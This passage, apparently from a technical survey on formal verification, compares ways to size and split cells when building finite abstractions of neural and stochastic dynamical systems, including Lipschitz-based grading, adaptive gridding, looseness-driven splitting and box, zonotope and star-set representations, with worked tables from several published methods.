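The direction in which cells are short can matter more than where the small cells are. Suppose that in four dimensions the factor of 10 applies only to the first variable, which affects only its own next value. The other three variables keep their values from one step to the next. Cells in the sensitive part then need to be short only along the first variable's axis. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the cell counts are as follows.

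| | Cubes | Boxes short in the first variable where needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same cells everywhere | 100,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Graded cells | 5,009,500 | 14,500 |

Reshaping the uniform grid saves a factor of 1,000, and grading the boxes saves a further factor of 6.9. Grading cubes by a scalar $L$ that ignores direction saves only a factor of 20.

The formula for $h(x)$ is circular in practice, because the bound $L$ has to hold on the whole cell and so depends on the cell's size. A program can instead start with large cells, compute $L$ on each, and halve the sides until $Lh \le \epsilon$. Halving can make the cells up to twice as fine as necessary along each axis, and so produce up to $2^n$ times as many cells as the formula predicts.

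### Fewer cells do not always mean far fewer transitions

Every enclosure in the graded grid has the same width, but the number of cells it meets depends on where it lands. In the two-dimensional example with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the graded grid has 500 sensitive cells of side 0.01 and 95 calm cells of side 0.1. An enclosure 0.1 wide meets on average 4 calm cells or $11^2 = 121$ sensitive ones. The uniform grid has 10,000 cells and 98,500 transitions wherever the enclosures land. If we ignore the cells along the border between the two parts, the graded grid has the following numbers.

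| Where the enclosures land | Transitions | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| All in the calm part | 2,380 | 41-fold |
| Evenly over the whole space | 5,861 | 17-fold |
| Each part maps into itself | 60,880 | 1.6-fold |

Grading works better than one would expect from the number of cells if trajectories pass through the sensitive region only once, but it barely reduces the size of the graph if they stay there. A short simulation of the model is enough to tell which case applies before building the abstraction.

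The best cell sizes also depend on the objective. The rule $h = \epsilon/L$ limits the widest enclosure. Minimising the average width for a given number of cells instead means minimising $\int L h\,dx$ with $\int h^{-n}dx$ fixed, which gives $h \propto L^{-1/(n+1)}$. In two dimensions, the sensitive cells should then be only about 2.2 times smaller than the calm ones, rather than 10 times. The saving in cells over a uniform grid with the same average width falls from 17-fold to about 1.3-fold. Grading therefore gives large savings only when the aim is to limit the widest enclosure. That aim is reasonable for a safety proof, because one false edge can make the proof fail, but we can't tell which edge that will be before the property is known.

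Both objectives also account for only one step of the dynamics. Tabbara and colleagues prove that on uniform grids the error of their computed values shrinks in proportion to the cell size if $\gamma L < 1$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor per step and $L$ measures the stretching. Otherwise, small differences between states can grow faster than discounting reduces their effect. For the car, $\gamma = 0.96$ and $\gamma L$ is about 1.25, so this rate is not guaranteed, although the classifications remain sound.

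### Adaptive gridding for systems with noise

Soudjani and Abate (2013), in *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures for the Abstraction and Verification*, gave an algorithm that splits cells according to local sensitivity, for noisy systems with known dynamics. They wanted to compute the probability that a system stays in a safe set $A$ for $N$ steps. Their abstraction is a Markov chain, which has a single probability for each transition instead of the interval used in an IMDP. They pick a representative point in each cell and compute the probability of moving from that point to every other cell.

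The error arises because other points in the cell have different probabilities. Let $t(s'|s)$ be the probability density of moving from $s$ to $s'$, and let $h_{ij}$ bound how fast this density changes as $s$ moves within cell $i$ and $s'$ lies in cell $j$. If $\delta_i$ is the diameter of cell $i$, the error in the final probability is at most

$$\max_i \; N\,\delta_i \sum_j h_{ij}\,\mathrm{vol}(A_j).$$

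The sum runs over destinations, because a change in the starting point changes the probability of reaching each of them. The maximum appears because each step adds at most the error of the current cell, while the errors of later steps enter only as an average over possible successors, which can't exceed the worst of them. After $N$ steps the total is at most $N$ times the worst cell's contribution. With a bound of this form, splitting any cell other than the worst is usually wasted effort, so the algorithm works towards equal errors, as the rule $h = \epsilon/L$ does:

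1. Start from any partition, even a single cell.
2. Compute the error term of every cell.
3. If the largest term exceeds the allowed error, halve that cell along its longest side and return to step 2.

Soudjani and Abate prove that each cut multiplies the cell's diameter by at most $\sqrt{1 - 3/(4n)}$ in $n$ dimensions, a guaranteed reduction of about 21% in two dimensions but only 10% in four. They rejected cutting every side at once, which would shrink the cell faster, because it produces more cells.

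Each split also changes the destination cells of other cells, so step 2 may have to update errors across the whole grid. A variant uses one constant $h_i$ per starting cell, valid for all destinations, and splits every cell above the threshold in each round. In tests with three to six variables, it produced more cells but ran faster when the allowed error was small and the dimension was high.

For a model $x' = f(x) + v$ with Gaussian noise, the transition density changes quickly with $x$ where $f$ does. In one dimension, this sensitivity is at most $0.24\,|f'(x)|/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Halving $\sigma$ makes the bound four times as large everywhere, but doesn't change where it is high. Soudjani and Abate note that with little noise, each cell has few likely successors, but the grid needs more cells.

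They compared the algorithm with a uniform grid on randomly generated linear systems with two, three and four variables, averaging the cell counts over 30 runs. The adaptive grid always needed fewer cells for the same guaranteed error, and had a lower guaranteed error for the same number of cells. But they used a local error bound for the adaptive grid and a global one for the uniform grid. The global bound uses the largest constant and the largest diameter anywhere, so some of the advantage must come from the better bound. In their case study, replacing the global bound with the local one on the same uniform grid of 64 cells lowered the guaranteed error from 7,095 to 1,577. On another uniform grid, it lowered the error from 864 to 90.

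### How much of the effect of shape comes from the bound?

Soudjani and Abate's case study was a model of gene regulation with three variables, two of which vary over a much smaller range than the third. They computed the guaranteed error on two grids, using five increasingly tight bounds. One grid had 64 cells with the same proportions as the safe set, each 0.027 by 0.053 by 3.25. The other had 41 nearly cubic cells, each 0.11 by 0.21 by 0.32.

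| How the density's change within a cell is bounded | Elongated cells | Nearly cubic cells | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter times the length of the gradient | 1,577.3 | 90.3 | 17.5 |
| The same after rescaling the variables | 283.4 | 42.4 | 6.7 |
| Each partial derivative times its own side | 167.3 | 33.5 | 5.0 |
| Largest density minus smallest | 48.6 | 24.1 | 2.0 |
| Integral of the difference between densities | 13.5 | 7.8 | 1.7 |

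They conclude that nearly cubic cells and rescaling are important. The table supports this for the bound in its top row, which is the scalar rule with a diameter in place of the longest side. As the bounds get tighter, the advantage of nearly cubic cells shrinks from 17.5-fold to about twofold. The last row somewhat exaggerates this trend, because two densities can differ by at most 2 in total, so with $N = 10$ that bound can never exceed 20. Even without that row, most of the apparent effect of shape came from how the error was bounded. A splitting rule that relies on a loose bound will therefore use cells to produce shapes that make the bound smaller. But the tightest bound is too slow to use inside the loop, because it took 17.9 hours on the 64 cells, while the scalar one took three minutes.

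None of these numbers is useful as a guarantee, because they are all above 1 and an error in a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Soudjani and Abate chose coarse grids to make the differences visible. With rescaled variables, their adaptive algorithm produced 15,236 cells with a guaranteed error of 7.68. Recomputing the error on the finished grid with a tighter bound gave 1.94, still above 1.

They describe the method as property-dependent because the bound is for staying in a given set for a given time. But $N$ multiplies every cell's error equally, so it affects when the loop stops, not which cell it splits next. Inside the safe set, the order of the splits depends only on the dynamics and the current grid. The method is therefore closer to a priori splitting than its description suggests, though its guarantee still depends on the property. Lavaei and colleagues note that guarantees tailored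 to a specification can be less conservative, while those that hold for whole classes of properties take more computation.

### Cell sizes from an estimated constant

When the dynamics are unknown, the Lipschitz constant has to be estimated from data. In *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) sample pairs of consecutive states and estimate the transition density by summing smooth bumps, one placed at each pair. They take the largest slope of this estimate, average it over repeated runs, and add a margin for the estimation error. Soudjani and Abate's global bound turns the result into a cell size.

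In their example, a linear system with two variables must reach a target within three steps while avoiding another region. They obtain a constant of 0.0722 from 2,000 samples and choose cells of size 0.1, which keeps the error in the probability of doing so below 0.1. The error bound is the product of the number of steps, the cell size, the constant and the area considered, so here it is about 0.022 per unit of area.

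Because there is only one constant, the grid is uniform. Zhang and colleagues say that the same method could estimate a constant for each region, which would allow a graded grid, but each region would need enough samples of its own. Their estimation error falls as $m^{-1/(3+n)}$ for $m$ samples and $n$ state variables, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data with two variables and 128 times as much with four.

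The margin is also weaker than a certificate. It holds only in the limit of many samples, it bounds the average error of the estimate, not the error in a particular run, and it requires the user to supply bounds on the density's third derivatives. In *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, Zhang and Soudjani (2025) add a confidence level, so that the estimate is within its margin with a chosen probability, but they still leave out terms that vanish only as the data grow. They also assume that the density has bounded second derivatives with respect to the current state, which is false for a ReLU network with Gaussian noise where the network's slope jumps. They give a weaker result for systems that violate their assumptions.

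### Bounding the constant of a network

For a trained network, we can compute a guaranteed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$ from the weights. Practical methods use upper bounds because finding the exact constant is NP-hard for ReLU networks. If the bound is twice the true value everywhere, the rule $h = \epsilon/L$ produces $2^n$ times as many cells in $n$ dimensions as the true value would, or 16 times as many in four dimensions.

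The sensitivity bound that takes the least computation is the product of the layers' norms. Each layer can stretch distances by at most the norm of its weight matrix, and ReLU does not stretch them. The product ignores cancellation between neurons, and the errors of successive layers multiply. If each of six layers overestimates the stretch by 50%, the final bound is about 11 times too large. The bound is also the same for every cell, so it cannot help decide where cells should be small.

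A semidefinite program, which optimises over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, can account for much of the cancellation. Take two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$, and let $\Delta z_i$ and $\Delta v_i$ be the resulting changes in the input and output of neuron $i$. The slope of ReLU is between 0 and 1, so $\Delta v_i(\Delta z_i - \Delta v_i) \ge 0$. The program looks for the smallest $L$, together with nonnegative weights $\lambda_i$, such that

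$$L^2\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta y\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta v_i(\Delta z_i - \Delta v_i)$$

for all possible changes, where $\Delta y$ is the change in the network's output. The right side is never negative for the real network, so $\|\Delta y\| \le L\|\Delta x\|$. To make the bound local, one replaces the slope range from 0 to 1 with the range each neuron has on the cell.

Gründler and colleagues propagate intervals through the Jacobian. This method is local from the start and gives the whole growth matrix instead of a single number.

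Small networks show where each method gives loose bounds. The table includes the four-cell model from the first section and two simple functions written in deliberately awkward ways. The semidefinite program and the Jacobian intervals both use slope ranges computed on the given set with interval arithmetic.

| Network and set | True constant | Product of norms | Semidefinite program | Jacobian intervals |
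|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell model on $[0,4]$ | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Four-cell model on cell $C$ | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ on $[-1,1]$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same on $[1,2]$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ on $[1,2]$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, exactly one of the two neurons is active at any point except zero, but all the methods allow both to be active at once. Cutting the set at zero removes this error for the two local methods. In the last row, the outer neuron always receives zero, but interval arithmetic does not capture this and assigns the neuron an uncertain slope $s$. The derivative is $s - s = 0$, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and returns a range from $-1$ to 1. The semidefinite program accounts for the cancellation. Such errors grow with depth and with the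 number of neurons that switch within the cell.

This precision takes a lot of computation because the program's matrix has a row for every neuron, and solving it for each of a million cells is rarely practical. The program also measures distances by Euclidean length, so its constant must be multiplied by up to $\sqrt{n}$ for cubic cells. Because the constant is a single number, it again leads to cubic cells. A reasonable compromise is to solve the program once on a few large regions and use Jacobian intervals on individual cells. A large certified constant may reflect a loose bound rather than real stretching, so some methods choose which cells to split by how loose the bound is.

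### Sampled gradients can choose cells but not edges

Computing the gradient at a few points in a cell takes much less computation than certifying a bound. But the largest sampled gradient gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and an enclosure requires an upper bound.

Merging $A$ and $B$ in the four-cell model gives one cell, $[0,2)$. The gradient is zero at 1.6 and 1.8. If we took zero as the constant, the ball around $f(1) = 2.5$ would shrink to a single point in $C$, and the merged cell's only edge would go to $C$. But points below 0.375 move to values below 2, so they stay in the merged cell. The graph would be unsound because it would lack the self-loop for this transition.

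More samples make such a miss less likely but don't rule it out. If the steep part fills 1% of a cell, 100 random points all miss it with 37% probability. Conclusions about the space between samples require assumptions about smoothness, such as the derivative bounds of Zhang and colleagues, but a ReLU network can change slope abruptly anywhere in that space.

Sampled gradients are safe to use if they only decide where to split cells, because missing a steep region then only leaves a cell too large and its enclosure too wide. A program can therefore rank cells by sampled gradients, split the steepest ones, and compute certified bounds only on the final cells.

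## When should a cell be split because its computed bounds are loose?

A large Lipschitz constant is one reason for a wide enclosure. Another is a poor bounding method, which can give a wide enclosure even where the model does not stretch distances at all. Along each axis, the width of an enclosure is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{width of the enclosure} = \text{width of the image} + \text{looseness}.$$

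The width of a cell's image is real expansion, and looseness is what the bounds add. Splitting a cell usually reduces both, but it removes spurious transitions only by reducing looseness. Measuring widths can miss some looseness, because a box that fits the image on every axis can still have empty corners that cause spurious transitions, like the box around the parallelogram earlier.

In the four-cell model, the two parts are as follows.

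| Cell | Width of the image | Looseness of interval bounds | Looseness of linear bounds with $\alpha = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| $C$ | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| $D$ | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |

A rule based on sensitivity would split $A$ and $B$ first, because the slope reaches 0.8 in both, even though $A$ has no spurious edges. Interval bounds are loosest on $C$ and $D$, where the model is constant, while linear bounds are loose only on $B$. A splitting rule should therefore measure looseness with the same method used to compute the edges.

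The number of cuts needed also depends on the bounding method. With linear bounds, a single cut of $B$ at 1.5 makes the enclosures of both halves exact and removes the edge to $D$. With interval bounds, a piece of $C$ with side $w$ has the enclosure $2.9 \pm 0.8w$, which touches $D$ until $w$ drops below 0.125. Repeated halving must produce 16 pieces to remove this false edge. Linear bounds need no cuts of $C$, so a better bound can save many cells.

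### How quickly looseness shrinks

Suppose the input $z$ to a ReLU ranges over $[-h, h]$ on a cell. The upper line of the linear relaxation is $(z+h)/2$, which is $h/2$ above the ReLU at $z = 0$. The lower line is $\alpha z$, and the vertical gap between the two lines averages $h/2$ for any $\alpha$. If the input keeps one sign on the cell, the gap is zero.

For a range $[\ell, u]$ with zero inside it, the gap at zero is $-\ell u/(u - \ell)$. This is 0.5 for $[-1, 1]$ but only 0.18 for $[-0.2, 1.8]$, so a neuron whose input barely changes sign adds little looseness. A cut at the kink, where the slope jumps, removes the gap, while a cut elsewhere leaves a smaller gap on the side that still contains zero.

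The gap shrinks faster for smooth activations such as tanh, which have no kink. If the second derivative is at most $M$ in absolute value ($M$ is about 0.77 for tanh), the tangent at the centre of $[-h, h]$ stays within $Mh^2/2$ of the function. Two parallel lines $Mh^2$ apart therefore enclose the function, and halving the range divides this gap by four.

To see what this does to the graph, we can compare looseness with the side of the cells that the enclosure lands in. Looseness $\lambda$ along an axis adds $\lambda/\eta$ cells on average to the row of cells that the enclosure meets, where $\eta$ is their side. If we halve every cell, this ratio changes as follows:

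- With linear bounds and smooth activations, it falls by about half in every cell.
- With linear bounds and ReLU, it stays about the same in a cell that a kink crosses, but kinks cross a smaller share of the cells.
- With interval bounds, it can stay the same everywhere, even where the network is affine, as on $C$.

In two dimensions, a straight kink that runs from one side of a $k \times k$ grid to the opposite side crosses between $k$ and $2k - 1$ of the $k^2$ cells, which is 10 to 19% of a 10 by 10 grid and 1 to 2% of a 100 by 100 grid. But if a network has 64 neurons whose kinks each cross the whole space, the cells of a 64 by 64 grid still contain an average of one to two kinks each. A wide network may therefore need a very fine grid before linear bounds are exact on most cells.

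### Estimating looseness from samples

We usually can't compute the exact width of a cell's image, but we can estimate it by running the model from a few points in the cell and drawing the smallest box around the results. The amount by which the enclosure exceeds this box estimates how loose the enclosure is. This estimate doesn't require a property to verify, so it suits a priori splitting.

The estimate is too high on average because samples rarely reach the edges of the image. Twenty random points in an interval span about 90% of its width, but 20 random points in a four-dimensional cube span only a little over half the output's range if the output is the sum of the coordinates. Adding the cell's corners to the sample corrects this if the network is affine on the cell. As with sampled gradients, an error in this estimate can waste cells but can't make the graph unsound.

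Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, used samples in this way for systems with known dynamics and a neural controller. Their aim was to enclose all the states that the system can reach from an initial set after a given number of steps. Their greedy simulation-guided partitioner works as follows:

1. Simulate random points from the initial set, and draw a box around the results at each time step.
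2. Compute enclosures for the whole initial set at each time step, and put the set on a list.
3. Take from the list the piece whose enclosure is farthest from the sampled box.
4. If the piece's enclosures lie inside the sampled boxes at every step, accept it. Otherwise cut it in half, compute enclosures for both halves and add them to the list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty or the budget runs out, and return the union of all the enclosures.

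The sampled box surrounds the images of the whole initial set. A piece is therefore not split further if its enclosure stays inside this box, however loose that enclosure is. This is reasonable when only the outer limits of the reachable set matter. But in a finite abstraction each cell has its own outgoing edges, so we would have to compare each cell's enclosure with samples from that cell alone.

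Everett and colleagues also measured how much simple uniform splitting helps. They tested it on a double integrator, whose state is position and velocity and whose control input is acceleration. They defined the error as the area of the enclosure divided by the area of the sampled box, minus 1.

| Bounding method | Pieces | Time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds, network and dynamics separately | 1 | 0.023 | 654,556 |
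| Linear bounds, network and dynamics together | 1 | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Linear bounds, network and dynamics together | 16 | 0.263 | 34 |
| Semidefinite program | 1 | 42.57 | 207 |
| Semidefinite program | 16 | 670 | 12 |

Splitting the set into sixteen pieces and using linear bounds gave a smaller error than the semidefinite program on the whole set, and took less than 1% of the time. Splitting can therefore be a better use of computation than a more precise bound. Bounding the network and the dynamics separately, as in the first row, is an even larger source of looseness, because it assumes the controller can produce its most extreme outputs from any state in the set. A neural dynamics model avoids this problem if one network computes the whole next state.

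### Splitting by width in ReachMM-CG

Measuring looseness takes extra simulations, so some methods split on the total width of the enclosure instead. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) describes ReachMM-CG, another method for neural controllers and known dynamics. It builds on *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023), which encloses the reachable states in a box by simulating the box's lower and upper corners together. Linear bounds on the network limit the controls that can occur inside the box.

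ReachMM-CG processes each box as follows, one control interval at a time:

1. Simulate the box for a fraction $\gamma$ of the interval, and divide its new width by its initial width to get a growth factor $C$.
2. Predict the width at the end of the interval as $C^{1/\gamma}$ times the initial width. With $\gamma = 0.1$, growth of 2% in the first tenth predicts about 22% over the whole interval.
3. If the predicted width exceeds a limit $\varepsilon_i$ on any axis, return to the start of the interval and halve the box along every axis, which gives $2^n$ pieces. Repeat the test on each piece.
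4. Otherwise, simulate the box to the end of the interval.

The pieces form a tree with the initial box at its root. The parameter $D_p$ limits the depth of the tree, and $D_N$ limits the depth at which the program calls the network verifier. Deeper pieces reuse the linear bounds of an ancestor. With two state variables, $D_p = 6$ and $D_N = 2$ allow up to $4^6 = 4{,}096$ pieces but only 16 verifier calls per control interval.

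An error bound explains why there are two depths. Let $e(t)$ be the distance from the corners of the computed box to a true trajectory inside it. For a controller that acts continuously, Harapanahalli and colleagues prove that

$$e(t) \le e^{ct} e(0) + \frac{e^{ct}-1}{c}\,\ell_u\,\nu + \frac{e^{ct}-1}{c}\,\ell_w\,\omega.$$

Here $c$ bounds the growth rate of the box, $\nu$ is the largest error of the linear bounds at any single state, and $\omega$ is the size of the disturbance. The constants $\ell_u$ and $\ell_w$ bound how strongly the system responds to the control and the disturbance. The first term comes from the initial size of the box, and the second from the looseness of the network bounds. Splitting a box without a new verifier call reduces only the first term, while a call on the smaller box also reduces $\nu$. The two terms don't fully separate these sources, because $c$ describes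 the computed box and can be larger than the true growth rate.

The first experiment used a vehicle with four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. The table gives the volume of the box around the computed reachable set after 1.25 seconds, with $D_p = 2$ throughout. The limits $\varepsilon$ apply only to the two position variables.

| Splitting | Verifier depth $D_N$ | Time (s) | Final volume |
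|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1.85 | 1.988 |
| Adaptive, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 1 | 1.58 | 1.689 |
| Adaptive, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | 1 | 1.24 | 1.846 |
| Uniform | 2 | 4.27 | 0.803 |
| Adaptive, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 2 | 3.33 | 0.787 |
| Adaptive, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | 2 | 2.64 | 0.986 |

Adaptive splitting reduced the time by 14% to 38% and changed the volume by between −15% and +23%. Calling the verifier on smaller boxes changed the volume more. The two uniform runs used the same initial pieces and differed only in the depth of the verifier calls, and the volume was 60% lower in the deeper run. Most of the excess volume at the lower depth therefore came from loose network bounds.

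The second experiment compared ReachMM-CG with other splitting methods on the double integrator over five steps. ReachMM is the same method with uniform splitting, and ReachLP is Everett and colleagues' linear-bound method. ReachLipBnB splits according to Lipschitz constants from a semidefinite program.

| Method | Setting | Time (s) | Final area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachMM-CG | $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $D_p = 3$, $D_N = 1$ | 0.079 | 0.10 |
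| ReachMM-CG | $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $D_p = 6$, $D_N = 2$ | 0.833 | 0.0075 |
| ReachMM, uniform | $D_p = 2$, $D_N = 2$ | 0.259 | 0.15 |
| ReachMM, uniform | $D_p = 6$, $D_N = 2$ | 1.466 | 0.0090 |
| ReachLP, uniform | 4 | 0.212 | 0.15 |
| ReachLP, uniform | 16 | 3.149 | 0.010 |
| ReachLP, simulation-guided | 55 | 0.913 | 0.53 |
| ReachLP, simulation-guided | 205 | 2.164 | 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | 0.1 | 0.956 | 0.54 |
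| ReachLipBnB | 0.001 | 3.681 | 0.012 |

ReachMM-CG took 43% less time and produced a 17% smaller area than uniform ReachMM at $D_p = 6$. This is the fairest comparison for adaptive splitting because both methods use the same bounds.

Simulation-guided splitting did surprisingly badly. At the setting labelled 205, it left an area of 0.088, almost nine times the area left by the uniform split labelled 16. But the two labels count different things. The 205 is the number of enclosures computed, and each cut requires two, so the final set had about 103 pieces. Harapanahalli and colleagues describe the 16 as the number of initial partitions, but the running times suggest it is the number per axis, which would give 256 pieces. Going from 4 to 16 multiplied the time by 15, which fits a 16-fold increase in pieces better than a fourfold one.

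Even on that reading, the guided method does worse. The setting 55 corresponds to 28 pieces and left an area of 0.53, while 16 uniform pieces left 0.15. This is probably partly because the guided method ignores loose pieces inside the common sampled box, although they still add to the area of the union. The result shows that an adaptive rule can do worse than a uniform grid if it measures looseness against the wrong target, but it comes from a single small system and doesn't show that sampling is a bad guide in general.

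### From a moving set to a fixed partition

Both methods split a reachable set that moves with the system, whereas the cells of a finite abstraction stay in place. ReachMM-CG can wait until a box has grown before splitting it, which saves work early in the trajectory. An abstraction encloses each cell's image for only one step, so there is no choice of when to split, and errors don't build up inside an enclosure over several steps. The graph can still contain long spurious paths.

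The width test still applies, but it can't distinguish expansion from looseness. With linear bounds and $\alpha = 0$, the enclosures of $A$ and $B$ are both 0.8 wide. A limit of 0.5 would split both cells, although only splitting $B$ removes a false edge.

Network bounds can also be reused here, but the pieces keep the gap between the parent's lower and upper bounds. On $B$, the linear bounds are $2.1 + 0.4x$ and $1.7 + 0.8x$. If we cut $B$ at 1.5 and reuse them on the right half, the enclosure is $[2.7, 3.3]$, and the false edge to $D$ remains. Computing new bounds on that half gives exactly 2.9. Reuse therefore works well for cuts meant to reduce expansion, but cuts meant to tighten loose bounds need a new verifier call.

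### Aircraft collision avoidance on a fixed partition

In *Generating probabilistic safety guarantees for neural network controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) split a fixed state space before checking a property. Their networks choose among nine advisories for a pilot, such as "do not climb", based on the relative altitude of another aircraft, the vertical speeds of both aircraft and the time until they lose horizontal separation. Each possible previous advisory has its own network. The aircraft follow known dynamics with random accelerations.

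If the network can give several advisories in one cell, the abstraction has to allow each of them at every point of that cell. This makes the abstraction loose, because it ignores which states lead to which advisory. The algorithm starts with a single cell and uses a verifier to find which advisories are possible there. If there is more than one, it splits the cell and repeats the check on the new cells, stopping at a minimum size. Small cells therefore collect along the boundaries between advisories.

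Katz and colleagues tested two ways to split a cell. The first halves it along every axis. The second starts by running the network at the cell's corners. If the advisories differ, the cell needs to be split, so the program skips the verifier call and cuts only along axes on which neighbouring corners have different advisories.

| Splitting | Other aircraft's vertical speed fixed | Full model |
|---|---|---|
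| Uniform, minimum-size cells | 235.5 s | about 16,000 s (estimate) |
| Every axis | 21.9 s | 2,500 s |
| Guided by corners | 5.5 s | 656 s |

The corner rule was 43 times as fast as the uniform grid on the smaller model and about 24 times as fast on the full one. It can't miss an advisory, because a cell whose corners agree still goes to the verifier. But a cell in $n$ input dimensions has $2^n$ corners, so the rule suits networks with few inputs.

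This partition alone gave no useful safety guarantee. On the smaller model, it had 340,000 cells, and the upper bound on the probability of a near collision was 1 at 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Katz and colleagues then also split cells during model checking, wherever the current risk estimates for a cell's possible successors differed too much. This lowered the bound to 0.0305 with 8.9 million cells. Adding a rule that compared the risks of the possible advisories lowered it to 0.0268 with 12 million cells, about 5% of the number in a uniform grid of minimum-size cells.

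The later cuts were property-driven and addressed a different error. A large cell with a single advisory has no looseness in the controller, but its points can still move to many cells, and the checker uses the worst case among them. Splitting by looseness leaves such cells large. An a priori partition for a neural dynamics model may therefore also need to limit how much each cell actually expands.

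### Splitting rules from 2025 and 2026

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* gives a test for loose bounds that runs before any call to a network verifier. The method certifies that a network stays within $\epsilon$ of known dynamics. On each box, it replaces the dynamics with a first-order Taylor expansion plus a remainder that bounds the error, and it splits the box if the remainder is wider than $\epsilon$. It also splits the box if the verifier returns a counterexample that is false under the true dynamics, so this second test depends on the property being verified.

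To choose an axis, the method moves a short distance from the centre along each candidate, measures the error of the Taylor expansion, and favours the axis with the largest error. This is not always the axis along which the function changes fastest. For $f(x) = x_1^2 + 5x_2$ near the origin, the slope is largest along $x_2$, but the expansion is exact in that direction, so only cuts along $x_1$ reduce the remainder. Adams and colleagues instead choose the direction based on how far the linear bounds stretch the cell's edges.

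The same test would work on a neural dynamics model with smooth activations. A ReLU network has no second derivative at its kinks, but the gap between its linear bounds could replace the remainder.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives a condition for when a cut helps. The method encloses nonlinear dynamics between two affine functions and cuts the region along a grid line. If the slopes stay fixed, the enclosure becomes strictly tighter whenever one of the constant terms changes on at least one side of the cut. A program could use this condition to reject cuts that tighten neither side. If the bounds already fit exactly, no cut will pass. Akinwande and colleagues developed the method to check properties of neural controllers, but the condition doesn't depend on the property being checked.

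*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses a simpler rule, splitting a region along its longest edge when linear bounds can neither prove nor refute a safety condition there. The direction of the split depends only on the region's geometry, so the split may miss the source of the looseness.

### Tightening bounds without adding cells

If loose bounds are the only problem, a program can divide the cell temporarily, enclose the image of each piece and give the original cell all the resulting edges, without turning the pieces into cells. Everett and colleagues similarly divide their initial set and return the union of the pieces' enclosures.

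Splitting cell $C$ into 16 temporary pieces to compute its interval bounds gives the enclosure $[2.85, 2.95]$, which removes the false edge to $D$ and leaves the graph with four cells. Keeping the pieces as cells would add 15 nodes and replace the single real edge from $B$ to $C$ with seven edges. A permanent cut is more useful in $A$, whose two outgoing edges are both real.

Temporary pieces still require bound computations, so faster bounds make this kind of splitting more practical. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* describes a tool that prepares specialised code for a network once and reuses it on every piece. In the 2026 paper's tests on stability properties of a neural quadrotor controller, the same splitting procedure proved more properties within its time limit with this tool than with a standard bounding library.

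A cell can also be split on the sign of a neuron. The cut follows the kink where the neuron changes sign, whatever its direction, while cuts parallel to the axes can only confine a slanted kink to smaller and smaller boxes. However, the bounding method has to use the new sign constraint throughout the network. Akinwande and colleagues note that simple neuron splits may not tighten linear bounds directly, and that newer verifiers solve this by including the constraint when they optimise the bounds.

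A model can also be trained to need fewer cuts. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) trains neural dynamics models and controllers with a penalty on the size of their computed reachable sets, and increases the prediction horizon and the uncertainty gradually to keep training stable. But both the model's own expansion and loose bounds make these sets larger, so the penalty could also make the model stretch distances less than the physical system does. The resulting increase in model error would cancel some of the benefit when a proof has to cover the physical system.

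## What changes if cells or images are boxes, zonotopes or star sets?

A finite abstraction requires two independent choices of shape, one for the cells and one for the sets that enclose their images. A common combination is to divide the state space into boxes, enclose each box's image in a zonotope or star set, and check which boxes that set intersects.

A better-fitting image shape, like tighter bounds, removes only spurious transitions. Cell shape also affects the real transitions, because it determines which states share a node.

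### Definitions

A box gives a range for each variable. A zonotope has a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$, whose columns are its generators:

$$Z = \{c + G\xi : -1 \le \xi_i \le 1\}.$$

Each generator stretches the set along its own direction. If the generators lie along the axes, the zonotope is a box. With $n$ independent generators in $n$ dimensions, it is a parallelotope, or slanted box. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, because changing the sign of $\xi$ gives the opposite point.

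A star set replaces the limits on $\xi$ with any list of linear constraints on the coefficients:

$$\Theta = \{c + V\alpha : C\alpha \le d\}.$$

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, note that every bounded convex polyhedron can be written as a star set. A constrained zonotope keeps the limits on $\xi$ and adds linear equations $A\xi = b$. Ren, Calbert and Jungers (2021), in *Zonotope-based Controller Synthesis for LTL Specifications*, recall that constrained zonotopes are exactly the convex polytopes, so they describe the same shapes as bounded star sets. Ordinary zonotopes are more restricted. Each of their two-dimensional faces must be centrally symmetric, which rules out triangles, for example.

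### Five operations

| Operation | Box | Zonotope | Star set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map | Needs a new box around the result | Exact, by matrix multiplication | Exact, by matrix multiplication |
| ReLU | Exact for each neuron alone, but loses the links between neurons | Parallelogram for each neuron that changes sign | Triangle for each such neuron, or an exact split |
| Intersection with a box cell | Compare ranges | Linear program; the result may not be a zonotope | Linear program; the result is a star set |
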